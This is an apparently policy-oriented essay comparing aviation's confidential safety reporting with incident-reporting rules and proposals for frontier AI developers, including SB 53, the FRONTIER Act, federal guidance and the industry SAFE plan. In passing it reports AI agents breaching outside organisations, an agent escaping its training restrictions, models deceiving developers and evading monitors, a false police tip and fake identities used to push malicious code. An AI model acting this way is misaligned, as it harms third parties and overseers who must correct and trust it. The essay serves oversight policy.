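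The same organisation had automatic data that could have supported the tower's case. Between June 2022 and May 2025, its system flagged 874 encounters around the airport as potential risks. Reviewers classified none of them as a near midair collision. They mostly checked for rule violations, but a helicopter and a jet could come dangerously close while both followed their charts. Reviewers in the region also did not normally search for voluntary reports about the events they were examining. FAA officials later acknowledged that they had missed the signs.

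Others saw only part of the evidence. PSA reviewed its pilots' reports but had no access to the radar-based counts of close encounters. The pilots' and controllers' unions helped review reports and did not notice an increased risk of collision. The Army did not take part in the national program for sharing safety data, and its own system contained no reports of near misses in the area. Helicopter operators often did not know they had triggered a collision warning in another cockpit. When one operator found out, it changed its procedures.

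Formal protection had not removed fear inside the FAA either. Controllers had their own confidential reporting program, but waiving official penalties does little for employees who expect a hostile manager. Price's presentation to the NTSB's board, *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (2026), lists fear of retaliation for raising safety issues among the Air Traffic Organization's problems.

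Secrecy can keep reports from people who could act on them. At a later Senate hearing, which AVweb covered, the head of the American Association of Airport Executives said that pilots and controllers sometimes withheld safety information from airports because public-records laws might force airports to release it. An airport cannot repaint a confusing sign if nobody tells it that pilots keep misreading it. His association wants Congress to bar airports from disclosing such data to most outsiders. This might encourage people to share more with airports, but it would also make it harder for the public to learn whether an airport had ignored a warning.

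After the collision, the FAA restricted the airspace immediately and removed the dangerous section of Route 4 from its charts on 14 March 2025. It could have done so years earlier without finding anyone at fault. The NTSB's probable cause, quoted in FLYING's *NTSB Issues Recommendations After Fatal D.C. Collision*, included the placement of the helicopter route, the FAA's failure to regularly review routes and available data, and its failure to act on recommendations.

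The NTSB has asked the FAA to define a close encounter objectively and publish a database of such events. It also wants the FAA to tell everyone involved in a near miss promptly, while the data still exists. These measures don't depend on whether a pilot is willing to admit a mistake, though an automatic record can't show why the pilot made it.

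## What protection do AI developers get today when they report?

An AI developer that reports misbehaviour by its own model gets some confidentiality today, but no promise of leniency like the one the FAA makes to pilots. Many misalignment findings fall outside the reporting laws, which cover incidents and mostly apply only when there is serious harm, so a developer that finds deception in an internal test can often leave it unreported without breaking any rule. Several groups want a reporting system modelled on aviation's, but the most detailed proposal offers no legal protection.

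### California's rule on models that deceive their developers

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) applies to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Companies with annual revenue above $500 million have extra duties.

Developers must report four kinds of "critical safety incident", and three of them require harm. The first two are a death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and a death or injury after the developer loses control of a model. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the act defines as a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage.

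A model that deceives its developer is also a critical safety incident, even if nobody is hurt, but only if the case meets four conditions:

1. The model used deceptive techniques against its developer. Lying to a customer is not enough.
2. It used them to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring.
3. It did so outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour.
4. It did so in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

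If a model evades a monitor and lies about it to score higher on a test its developer designed to bring out deception, the developer does not have to report this, however alarming the result. The developer would have to report the same behavior during ordinary programming work for its staff if the deception also showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. If the model merely claimed to have finished a task it had abandoned, the developer could reasonably conclude that the model had not tried to subvert any control.

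The exemption for tests sensibly avoids discouraging them. Developers deliberately tempt their models to deceive them, and they might run fewer tests if they had to report every time a model did. But these tests are also where a developer is most likely to discover misalignment before it does harm. The findings that led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra came from the company's own tests, so at least some of them may have been exempt. The rule also gives a developer that wants to avoid filing reports some reason to monitor everyday use less closely.

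The fourth condition leaves a lot to the developer's judgement. The definition doesn't give a baseline for judging whether a risk has "materially increased" or explain how to measure the increase. A single lie about a small task might have no bearing on the risk of mass casualties, or it might be an early sign of behaviour that would be dangerous in a more capable model. A developer can honestly choose the milder reading and not report the lie, and officials can't question that choice if they never receive a report. Members of the public can also report incidents, but they rarely see what a model does inside the company.

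Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, by default every three months. Their published safety frameworks must cover the risk that a model will get around oversight. A worrying test result could therefore appear in a summary even when it is not a reportable incident, though the developer decides how much to include.

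### Secrecy without a waiver

A developer has 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. On the report form, the developer gives the date, briefly describes the incident, explains why it qualifies and states whether it involved internal use.

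SB 53 exempts these reports from California's public records law. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), the Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymised and aggregated information, in an annual report to the legislature and governor. Readers may still guess which company a report concerns, because so few companies train frontier models, whereas a pilot who reports to ASRS is one of many thousands.

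Although incident reports under SB 53 are kept from the public, California's attorney general, who enforces the act through civil penalties, may pass them on to other parts of government. The act has no equivalent of the rule that bars the FAA from using a pilot's report as evidence. In this respect it is closer to the FAA's failed program of 1975, in which the agency that could punish pilots also received their reports.

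SB 53 does not make it an offence to train a misaligned model, so the comparison with aviation is inexact. A pilot who reports entering controlled airspace without clearance admits a violation, but a developer that reports a deceptive model may have broken no rule. The developer can still be penalised if the report shows that it ignored its own published safety framework or misled the public about catastrophic risk. The act excuses a false statement made in good faith if it was reasonable in the circumstances. Like just culture, this provision separates honest error from dishonesty, but it covers what the company said about safety, not the incident itself.

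The act protects employees more clearly than it protects companies, which get no leniency when an employee reports. A developer may not retaliate against a covered employee for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues about its activities. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that these activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has violated the act. Large developers must also let these employees raise concerns anonymously inside the company.

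### Reporting in New York and the European Union

California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws that cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Under New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, developers will have to report incidents to DIGIT, an office the act created both to monitor incidents and to enforce the law.

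In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) argue that the RAISE Act gives some companies and other actors a reason to avoid reporting. They want the state to make reporting less burdensome and to set strong standards for documenting and reducing conflicts of interest. Those steps would help companies that find reporting a nuisance more than companies that fear what a report might reveal.

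They also raise a problem that aviation does not have. A pilot may give a self-serving account of an incident, but the aircraft cannot deceive investigators. Reinforcement learning can reward an AI model for misleading the people who test it or investigate an incident, and researchers have no reliable way to prevent this. An honest developer could therefore file an incorrect report because it believed its model's account.

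The European Union's AI Act requires developers to report "serious incidents" to regulators. GovAI notes that the EU does not require an independent investigation or make developers share what they learn with the rest of the industry.

A law that requires companies to report incidents can miss a misalignment finding made early enough to be useful. Wei and Heim distinguish an AI issue, a flaw in the system, from an incident, an event that caused harm or could have. A tendency to deceive is an issue, and it leads to an incident only when the model encounters circumstances in which the tendency matters.

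### Washington's voluntary guidance

On 16 October 2026, three federal agencies published a broader definition in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). The agencies were NIST, which sets technical standards, NSA, which secures national communications, and CISA, which protects civilian infrastructure from cyberattack. *Key Practices* uses "super intelligence" (SI), the Trump administration's term for AI. It defines an SI control incident as one in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set on the task, or the measures that keep humans in charge. The event counts even if it happens during training or testing and affects nobody outside the company.

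An SI control near miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one. Neither definition requires deception or a risk of catastrophe, so both cover much more misalignment than SB 53 does. But both still require an event, and a test that reveals a worrying tendency without any real risk to the operator's controls might not count even as a near miss.

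The definitions also exclude actions that an attacker directs, for example by hiding instructions in a web page that the agent reads. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive at the security company Mitiga calls this a blind spot, because the victim suffers the same damage either way. The exclusion is useful for studying misalignment because it separates a model that departed from its instructions from one that followed an attacker's.

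The guidance is voluntary. After a developer makes any legally required report, the agencies invite it to share further details of incidents and near misses with NIST and the NSA, including why the model did what it did. They also recommend that developers preserve model weights and logs, pause similar agents and check that containment works before restarting. If an incident happens during training, the fix should not make later misbehaviour harder to detect. Otherwise, a developer could train away the visible sign of misalignment and leave the cause in place.

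National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that following this advice creates a legal risk. The guidance does not mention legal privilege, which lets a company keep some communications with its lawyers out of court. Yet its recommendations are likely to become a benchmark for whether a developer behaved reasonably. A developer may therefore look careless if it ignores them, but following them produces a detailed account of its own failure. The article advises companies to have a lawyer direct investigations where appropriate. That may protect the company, but it could also make engineers more guarded and lessons harder to share.

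NIST plans to expand its guidance. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes a possible new section on misuse, malfunctions and other unintended actions, as well as work on what companies need to report and share.

The White House is developing a separate process. In October, its Super Intelligence Force announced that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and act quickly to remedy any harm. Hoefer writes that at its first formal meeting a few days later, the task force assigned Emil Michael, a senior official at the Department of War, to design a reporting process. The task force's demand is not a statute. The terms Michael draws up, and whether they bind other agencies, will determine how far officials could use a report against the developer that filed it.

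A process not established by statute can also end quickly. In 2022, the federal government set up a Cyber Safety Review Board, modelled on the NTSB, to investigate major hacks. The board existed only under an executive order, and the government dissolved it in January 2025 while it was investigating a breach of American telecommunications companies. A developer might reasonably ask how long a new federal office's promises would last.

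### What the FRONTIER Act would add

A bill before Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would require developers to report deception aimed at subverting their controls, unauthorised access to model weights, and loss of control over a model, even if nobody was harmed. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it on 23 July 2026 with four cosponsors from both parties.

| | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act, as introduced | October 2026 guidance |
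|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Law in California | Federal bill | Voluntary |
| Loss of control that hurts nobody | Reportable only if the deception rule applies | Reportable | A control incident if the agent's uninstructed actions are significant |
| Tests designed to elicit deception | Exempt from the deception rule | Exempt from the deception rule | No specific exemption |
| Who receives the report | California's Office of Emergency Services | A new under secretary of commerce | NIST and the NSA |
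| Deadline | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life | 72 hours | None in law |

The bill would also let the secretary of commerce suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use after making a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, and the secretary would have to make a new finding to renew it. The developer would get a quick hearing at which the government had to prove its case, and the secretary would have to lift the order once the risk had passed. Like an airworthiness directive, an order would depend on the danger, not on whether the developer was at fault.

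The bill sets a much higher bar for suspending a model than for requiring a report. A model that deceived its developer might have to be reported within three days, but the secretary could suspend it only after finding an imminent risk of mass casualties or enormous damage. The officials who received the report would not have to pass it to the secretary. Only the independent organisations that check the largest developers, roughly five companies, would have to refer such risks.

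The reporting channel would be confidential, and members of the public could use it. But the bill leaves out the whistleblower protections that appeared in an earlier draft, so an employee could still lose their job for reporting a model. It also gives the new office no power to demand documents, so officials would depend heavily on what the developer chose to tell them.

If Congress does not pass the bill before the current term ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, sees signs that mandatory incident reporting to Congress, whistleblower protection and "kill switches" could attract large majorities from both parties in the next Congress. However, President Trump opposes binding AI rules, and overriding his veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives. The bill would also displace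 the incident-reporting rules in California, New York and Illinois, which would make its weaknesses matter more.

### Who discovered the incidents of 2026?

Hugging Face itself discovered the July breach of its systems and disclosed it on 16 July. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its own agents were responsible. GovAI notes that California officials said the incident did not meet the state's threshold for a mandatory report. The breach was not known to have killed or injured anyone, so only the deception rule in SB 53 could plausibly have applied. That rule concerns deceiving one's own developer, which is different from breaking into another company.

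OpenAI notified EU authorities of the breach. The breach led to voluntary investigations that identified concrete ways to make AI systems safer, but GovAI considers the investigations too limited to have answered every important question. The breach would almost certainly count as a control incident under the federal definition published in October, but a developer could still decline to share the details.

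According to Matias and Zhang, OpenAI's announcement prompted other developers to search their own records, and they found similar incidents that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during tests going back to April. TechRadar reports that a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner had left the test machines connected to the live internet, while the models had been told they were in an offline simulation.

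This makes the case harder to classify. A model that attacks what it believes is a practice target may be following its instructions, in which case the main fault lies with the people who connected it to the internet. But a model might also notice signs that the target is real and attack anyway. A useful report would need enough detail to show which of these happened, and SB 53's "short and plain statement" may not provide it.

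Anthropic itself detected the events it disclosed in October. It reported the 20 unfinished visa applications to the government, and the State Department said its systems had not been compromised. The White House then demanded immediate disclosure from all developers. Anthropic's candour therefore brought closer attention to its competitors as well.

The false tip to the Philadelphia police shows that a reporting deadline may not limit how long a developer takes to discover an incident. Anthropic's model sent the tip on 18 July, and the company took 72 days to detect it. When Anthropic told the police in early October, they had had false information about a homicide for more than ten weeks. If SB 53 had required a report, one filed at that point would still have been on time, because the 15-day period would have begun only when Anthropic discovered the tip.

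Other developers were also slow. OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after its agents reached a government health portal, and Google took about four months to confirm a May breach by its Gemini model, according to TechRadar. The article's author counts about 30 incidents that four developers disclosed between July and October and estimates the true number at more than 80. The higher figure is his own tally, and he works for a company that sells security services. But the developers' searches after July suggest that the list of known cases was incomplete.

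The incidents have strengthened calls for broader duties. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for future policy and argue that California must ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. On 18 November, Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations that would go further. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) lists wider incident reporting, independent safety testing throughout training and a state power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. These measures would make it harder for a developer to stay silent, but they would also make the potential consequences of reporting more serious, and none of them would soften those consequences for a company that reports early.

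### What SAFE borrows from NASA

The proposal closest to ASRS comes from industry. In August 2026, members of the Open Secure AI Alliance, including Nvidia, Cisco and Hugging Face, published a draft plan for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) cites ASRS as an example of the kind of learning SAFE is meant to achieve. Companies would report incidents and near misses confidentially, and SAFE would look for recurring failures and publish advice on preventing them.

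Members would have to report whenever an AI system entered another party's system without authorisation or breached confidential information. They would also have to report certain near misses and any agent that kept probing a live target after its operator suspected it had no permission. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* reports that a member would warn affected organisations as soon as possible, send SAFE a confidential report within four business days, publish a preliminary account within 30 days where appropriate and describe its repairs within 90.

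In cases like Anthropic's in July, the draft would clearly require a developer to report the breach, even if the developer or its model had believed that the target was simulated. But the rules are mainly about security. If a model lied to its developer without entering another system or exposing confidential data, the developer might not have to report it.

Justin Boitano, an Nvidia vice president, told Axios that SAFE follows NASA's system, and compared the software that runs an agent and records its actions to a flight recorder. The comparison fits an accident investigation better than ASRS, whose analysts rely on what the pilot tells them. Detailed logs would give SAFE better evidence than a pilot's memory, but they would also make it harder to hide which company was involved. Publishing an account within 30 days might make that impossible.

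SAFE also has no formal safe harbour, and the Linux Foundation stresses that members' existing legal duties would continue. A private body cannot promise that a regulator will waive a fine or that a victim will not sue. NASA's ASRS can offer reporters some protection from penalties because the FAA agreed to limit its own powers.

The alliance hopes that companies will take part anyway, because cybersecurity firms already share information about threats. An Nvidia executive told Axios there had been "very little pushback". That is encouraging, but cybersecurity firms usually share what attackers did to them or their customers. SAFE would ask a developer to explain how its own system attacked someone else, which is more awkward to volunteer.

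Gabriel Accascina, a former United Nations official and a commercial pilot, once clipped a corner of controlled airspace after another radio call blocked part of the controller's instruction. He reported it to NASA through ASRS because he trusted an agency with no power to punish him. In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, he supports the analogy with ASRS but points out that SAFE has no equivalent of NASA, since the participating companies would run it and governments could join only as observers. He wants public-interest institutions to help define incidents and distribute the lessons, which he thinks should be public by default even when the reports are confidential.

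A reader, Justin Philip Flores, questioned whether the bargain could work. He thought lawmakers would find it hard to offer AI companies immunity after so many escapes from testing environments. He also noted that air traffic controllers can see an aircraft stray without a report from the pilot, whereas AI developers usually hold the evidence themselves. Accascina replied that SAFE would at least create a common record. That would address the lack of shared information, but it wouldn't provide an independent witness.

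### Should developers have to report near misses?

The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's safety body, wants to keep near misses out of most mandatory reporting. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes the continuing exchange of safety information from formal reports to an authority. The exchange depends on trust, and the Forum warns that it will quickly lose its value if companies fear penalties, lawsuits or competitive harm. The Forum therefore considers voluntary channels generally better for near misses and early warnings, and wants to ensure that voluntarily sharing information does not accidentally trigger a legal duty to report it.

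GovAI recommends requiring developers to report near misses and extending the duty to incidents during training, testing and internal use. It also recommends independent investigations of sufficiently serious cases, rules on which data developers must preserve, and checks that developers have made the fixes they planned.

The disagreement depends partly on whether companies will voluntarily share enough. The Forum's members, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, signed a sharing agreement in March 2025. The Forum credits it with concrete safety improvements but does not name any. The agreement covers vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities such as model autonomy, but it does not clearly cover a model's tendency to deceive its developer. It was also more than a year old when OpenAI's disclosure prompted other developers to recheck their records. This weakens the case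 for relying on voluntary exchange alone, though it does not prove that the agreement failed, since companies cannot share incidents they have not noticed.

The Forum's concern about volume is reasonable, because officials could miss important reports if every odd result in a test required a formal one. But the Forum's members would also bear the cost of complying with a broader duty, so they have an interest in a narrow one. A possible compromise is the European aviation system, which requires reports of events that may pose a significant risk and has voluntary reporting for other hazards.

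Wei and Heim also favour separate systems where policymakers want both learning and accountability. They suggest that one could be a voluntary scheme like the FAA's, used to collect lessons, and the other could let citizens report harm and prompt regulators to audit the companies responsible. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has proposed a similar combination of mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting, with an independent agency to investigate significant incidents.

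Separating reporting from enforcement protects a developer only if the regulator cannot use the candid report in an enforcement case. In aviation, the FAA can build its case from an air traffic controller's evidence without using the pilot's report. When an AI model harms someone outside the company, citizens could supply such evidence, as Hugging Face did in July, but they cannot when the only evidence of misalignment is a test result inside the company.

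GovAI's proposed trials of safe harbours would address developers' fear of reporting more directly. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* outlines an earlier version, in which the law would shield companies from liability arising from taking part in a reporting scheme. Companies would face penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting, which approved auditors could help detect. A developer would then risk more by hiding a finding than by disclosing it, provided the auditors had a realistic chance of discovering the omission.

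## Would waiving penalties be enough to make a developer look and report?

Waiving penalties would probably not be enough. A pilot who qualifies for the waiver loses little by reporting an error, but a developer that reports misalignment would still have to stop training, which may cost it far more than a fine. The developer also risks little by staying silent if nobody else is likely to discover the problem. The waiver could still change its decision if regulators also made concealment riskier, or made the halt cheaper for developers that report.

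### How a developer's position differs from a pilot's

A pilot who reports to NASA spends some time filling out a form. Once the waiver removes the fine or suspension, almost nothing else discourages her from reporting, because the FAA needs other evidence to bring a case.

An airline that has to ground its own aircraft is a closer comparison, but it usually knows what it must do to fly again. The FAA approved an inspection method for the grounded 737-9s within 18 days. A developer may not know how to repair a misaligned model or how to prove that it has, so a regulator could reasonably keep the halt in place for months.

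Competition gives a developer more to lose from the halt. Its report might reveal to rivals which training method went wrong, and the halt would give them time to catch up. An airline reveals no trade secrets when it warns others about a misleading chart. Wei and Heim doubt that the FAA's voluntary model suits AI, partly for this reason. Developers have already been reluctant to share details of their models and training data, which others may need in order to learn from an incident.

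The model has also worked poorly for railroads. The Federal Railroad Administration set up a confidential reporting system inspired by ASRS and had NASA run it. Wei and Heim report that only 23 of 800 American railroads took part, and some of those withdrew because they thought it ineffective. The count doesn't show how much of the country's rail traffic the 23 carried, but it suggests that companies may stay away even when NASA receives the reports and keeps them confidential.

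Pilots also had unions to vouch for ASRS, while the AI industry has virtually none. An engineer who discovers misalignment has no organisation to negotiate protection for her or tell her whether she can trust a regulator's promise. The Frontier Model Forum can negotiate for developers, but it represents her employer.

There are far fewer frontier AI developers than pilots, which makes it harder to spot patterns. NASA alerted the FAA to the Las Vegas hazard after a second pilot reported it, but with only a handful of developers, a second report might never come. A regulator that deals with so few companies may also grow too close to them, as the FAA did with Southwest. On the other hand, a regulator could plausibly test every frontier model, while it could not put an inspector in every cockpit.

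Finally, pilots and regulators mostly agree on what a violation is. If a controller assigns 8,000 feet and the aircraft flies at 7,500, the pilot has deviated from the clearance. But if a model misleads its overseers in three of 1,000 test runs, its engineers may disagree about whether the model is misaligned or the test is faulty.

Companies can exploit that kind of doubt. Wei and Heim recount that when the rules on which defect documents to hand over were unclear, US car manufacturers denied that defects existed or affected safety. One later recalled vehicles for the problems the regulator had identified. Some state data breach laws exempted encrypted data, and companies used the exemption even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1 per cent.

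### Who else could discover the misalignment?

Radar may expose a pilot whether or not she reports. Justin Philip Flores objected to the SAFE proposal on CircleID, arguing that an AI overseer would see only what developers volunteered. One of his examples was ROME, an AI agent that escaped its restrictions while Alibaba was training it. A cloud firewall detected the escape, which the training team first took for an ordinary security incident. They traced it to their own agent only by matching the firewall's alert times to their training records. According to Flores, the team then mentioned the escape as an anecdote in a much longer research paper, and the media took months to notice.

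The case only partly supports him. The firewall detected behaviour the developer had not noticed, so a developer isn't always the first to know. But only the developer had the records that explained the alerts. An outsider who saw the same traffic might have blamed a human hacker.

Outsiders have also discovered misbehaviour without the developer's help, as Hugging Face did in July. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026), a criminological study of the year's incidents, describes an independent laboratory's finding that, as early as March, AI agents had probed public data providers for weaknesses when ordinary ways of retrieving data failed. In July, the UK government's AI Security Institute tested agents built on models from Anthropic and OpenAI and deliberately gave them internet access. The agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. In one case, they created fake identities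 to try to persuade a real software maintainer to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused.

These discoveries involved models that outsiders could test or that had reached outside systems. A model still in training may deceive its overseers without leaving the company's network, in which case the developer holds the test results, the logs and the model itself. A pilot can't change a radar track after the flight, but a developer can train the model further, which may remove the visible signs of deception before an inspector arrives.

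Nobody can calculate from the known cases how likely a developer that stays silent is to be caught. Lemieux and Abouzeid caution that their record contains only departures that somebody observed and disclosed, so it cannot be used to estimate how often such behaviour occurs.

Aviation has the same problem with errors that nobody else saw, such as a misread checklist. It matters less there because reporting is so small a burden for the pilot that even a slight chance of exposure, or a wish to warn other pilots, may be reason enough to file. By contrast, outsiders are unlikely to detect a developer's internal finding, and reporting it is a heavy burden for the developer.

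### Why leniency need not weaken deterrence

Contrary to a common objection to leniency, letting people escape punishment by confessing need not make them offend more freely, as Kaplow and Shavell (1994) showed in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*. In their basic model, people can gain from a harmful act. An authority examines each person with probability *p* and imposes a sanction *s* on anyone it finds to have committed the act. People who are indifferent to risk will commit the act only if they gain at least *ps*, the expected sanction.

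The authority then offers a smaller sanction, *r*, to those who report themselves. An offender will accept if *r* is no greater than *ps*. Suppose the full fine is 1,000 and the authority catches one offender in ten, so the expected fine is 100. If the authority sets a fine of 100 or slightly less for those who report themselves, offenders have no reason to stay silent. The act still costs about 100, so people who would gain less than that still won't commit it. Behaviour hardly changes, but the authority no longer has to examine those who confess. People who dislike risk also benefit, because they pay a definite 100 instead of risking a fine of 1,000.

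This does not justify fully waiving every penalty. If people who reported faced no penalty, they could commit an offense, confess and keep the whole gain. The danger is smaller for pilots, because they don't misread charts for profit and the FAA excludes deliberate violations. It is also smaller for developers, because even without a fine they lose training time to the halt, which gives them a strong reason to avoid misalignment.

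But the halt also limits what the regulator can offer. In Kaplow and Shavell's model, the authority can reduce *r* as far as necessary, and should reduce it most when it has little chance of catching the offender. A regulator can reduce a fine to zero, but it cannot waive the halt without giving up the safety measure. Unless the regulator pays developers to report, a developer that reports will still bear at least the loss from the halt.

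Kaplow and Shavell also allow for mistakes. If an examination misses a guilty person with probability *q*, the chance of punishment falls from *p* to *p*(1 − *q*). A regulator might examine half of all frontier models but miss four-fifths of the misaligned ones it examines, perhaps because further training had hidden the signs. The developer of a misaligned model would then face only a one in ten chance of being caught.

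In their model, some people may stay silent because the discount is too small, because they underestimate the sanction, or because they don't realise that they have broken a rule. Others stay silent because they know that the authority is unlikely to catch them, as would a developer that holds the only evidence.

Reports may not save an AI regulator much money. Kaplow and Shavell give the example of police who watch for speeding from the roadside, where the same number of officers is needed even if some drivers confess. Similarly, evaluators stationed at every developer would all have to stay after one developer reported a finding, although they could learn from the report what to look for elsewhere.

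### Adding the cost of a halt

The following illustration extends this reasoning to a developer that has already found misalignment. It is not Kaplow and Shavell's, and its numbers are invented. The developer wants to keep its costs as low as possible, so it reports if:

halt cost + penalty < *p* × (later halt cost + concealment penalty)

Here *p* is the chance that somebody discovers a finding the developer has concealed. Suppose a halt costs 100 whenever it comes, each penalty is 20, and *p* is 0.1. Reporting costs 120. Concealment costs 12 on average, a tenth of 120. If the regulator waives the penalty for developers that report, the cost of reporting falls to 100, which is still more than eight times the cost of concealment.

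The table keeps the waiver and shows three further changes that would each make reporting cheaper than concealment.

| Change made in addition to the waiver | Cost of reporting | Expected cost of concealment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0.1 × (100 + 20) = 12 |
| The chance of discovery rises to 0.9 | 100 | 0.9 × (100 + 20) = 108 |
| The concealment penalty rises to 950 | 100 | 0.1 × (100 + 950) = 105 |
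| The halt costs 30 for developers that report, and the concealment penalty rises to 250 | 30 | 0.1 × (100 + 250) = 35 |

Without the waiver, the developer would stay silent in all three cases, because reporting would cost it 120 in the first two and 50 in the third.

A 90 per cent chance of discovery would require outsiders to see much of what happens inside a developer. That chance may be achievable for misbehaviour that reaches other companies' systems, but it is hard to imagine for a single internal test result unless evaluators have direct access to the tests.

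The penalty of 950 requires no such access, but it is more than nine times the cost of the halt. Kaplow and Shavell cap the sanction, for instance at everything the offender owns, and a young company might be unable to pay that much. A court might also hesitate to impose a fine that could ruin a company for misreading an ambiguous test about which two engineers had honestly disagreed.

The last option requires less from inspectors and courts. A regulator might make the halt less disruptive by reviewing the model quickly or letting unrelated work continue. But it should not reward the developer by letting it resume early, because that would expose the public to the danger the halt was meant to prevent.

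Smaller changes can also work in combination. If the chance of discovery were 0.5 and a halt still cost 100, any concealment penalty above 100 would be enough. If the halt also cost only 30 for developers that report, the regulator would need no concealment penalty, because a developer that stayed silent would already lose 50 on average from the risk of a later halt.

### A developer may prefer not to look

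Kaplow and Shavell mostly assume that people know what they have done, but a developer has to test its model to find out whether it is misaligned. Pfaff and Sanchirico's *Environmental Self-Auditing* (2000) analyses a company's decision whether to look for violations in the first place. It begins with the Coors Brewing Company, which found through a costly review of its Colorado brewery that spilled beer was causing illegal ethanol emissions. The state would never have known about the emissions if Coors had not disclosed them, but it used the disclosure to seek more than $1 million in fines.

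Pfaff and Sanchirico show that ordinary fines lead companies to investigate too little, for two reasons. An investigation creates documents and leaves employees knowing what it found, so the regulator is more likely to learn of any violation the company decides not to fix. A company that hasn't investigated is also less likely to be caught, so finding and fixing a problem saves it less in expected fines than the public gains from the fix.

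The same difficulty appears in the illustration. Suppose testing costs 2 and finds misalignment 30 per cent of the time. With the cheaper halt and the concealment penalty of 250, a developer that looks and reports what it finds expects to pay 2 + (0.3 × 30) = 11. If it doesn't look, the model is misaligned just as often, but the developer pays only if someone else notices. Its expected cost is then 0.3 × 0.1 × 100 = 3, provided ignorance carries no penalty. Because the developer would report any misalignment it found, it chooses not to look.

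| Arrangement, with the waiver | Looking and reporting | Not looking, if ignorance carries no penalty | Penalty for ignorance needed to make looking cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of discovery of 0.9 | 32 | 27 | About 19 |
| Concealment penalty of 950 | 32 | 3 | About 967 |
| Cheaper halt and concealment penalty of 250 | 11 | 3 | About 267 |

A penalty for concealment doesn't make a developer look for misalignment, because a developer that never ran the test has concealed nothing. The prospect of independent discovery encourages developers both to test for misalignment and to report it. If outsiders will probably notice the misalignment anyway, the developer gains little by remaining ignorant, and a small penalty is enough to make it test.

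Pfaff and Sanchirico's ideal solution is to fine companies more if they have not investigated. Since a regulator often cannot tell which companies have investigated, they look for signs the regulator can observe. Under what they call inverse negligence, a company pays extra for a harm that it would have fixed if it had known about it. Criminal law usually does the opposite and punishes people more severely if they knew. An AI regulator could apply inverse negligence by penalising a developer for not running a standard test if misalignment came to light that the test would have revealed. The developer might then run only the standard tests, but that would still be better than running none.

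Another of their proposals would clash with a concealment penalty. They suggest a lower fine when the regulator catches a violation through a revealing internal document, because such a document is a sign that the company investigated. In their example, investigating doubles the chance of being caught from 15 to 30 per cent. The regulator finds a document in 70 per cent of cases involving companies that investigated and 20 per cent of cases involving those that did not. The fines balance if the company pays one and a third times the harm when there is a document and eight times the harm when there isn't. (The article's text has one-third instead of one and a third, but the sums do not work with that figure.)

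If a developer found deception by its model and hid it, the internal report of that deception would earn the discount under this scheme, even though it would also be the best evidence of concealment. Pfaff and Sanchirico wanted companies to look for harm and fix it, whether or not they disclosed it. A regulator that also wants disclosure would have to distinguish records that show a developer looked for problems from records that show it hid what it found.

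*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes a safe harbour meant to encourage developers to look for violations. It follows regimes that reduce or remove penalties for those who find violations through systematic auditing, disclose them promptly and correct them, except in certain serious or bad-faith cases. A developer would have to look to qualify, but the most it could gain is relief from the penalty, and in the illustration the halt costs five times the penalty.

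The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has offered a similar bargain since the 1990s. Under its 1995 policy, it waived the part of a fine based on the violation's gravity if a company found the violation through a systematic audit, disclosed it within 10 days and corrected it within 60. A company that met the other conditions but found the violation by chance still got 75 per cent off that part of the fine, so auditing systematically saved it only the remaining quarter.

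In *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004), Pfaff and Sanchirico compared the violations that companies disclosed under this policy with those that ordinary enforcement uncovered, and found that the disclosed ones were typically minor. The policy excluded violations that might cause serious harm, which could explain part of the difference. But the pattern also fits a danger they had described in 2000, that companies might admit to small harms to divert attention from large ones. A developer could likewise report many trivial lies by its model and leave out the one that would trigger a halt.

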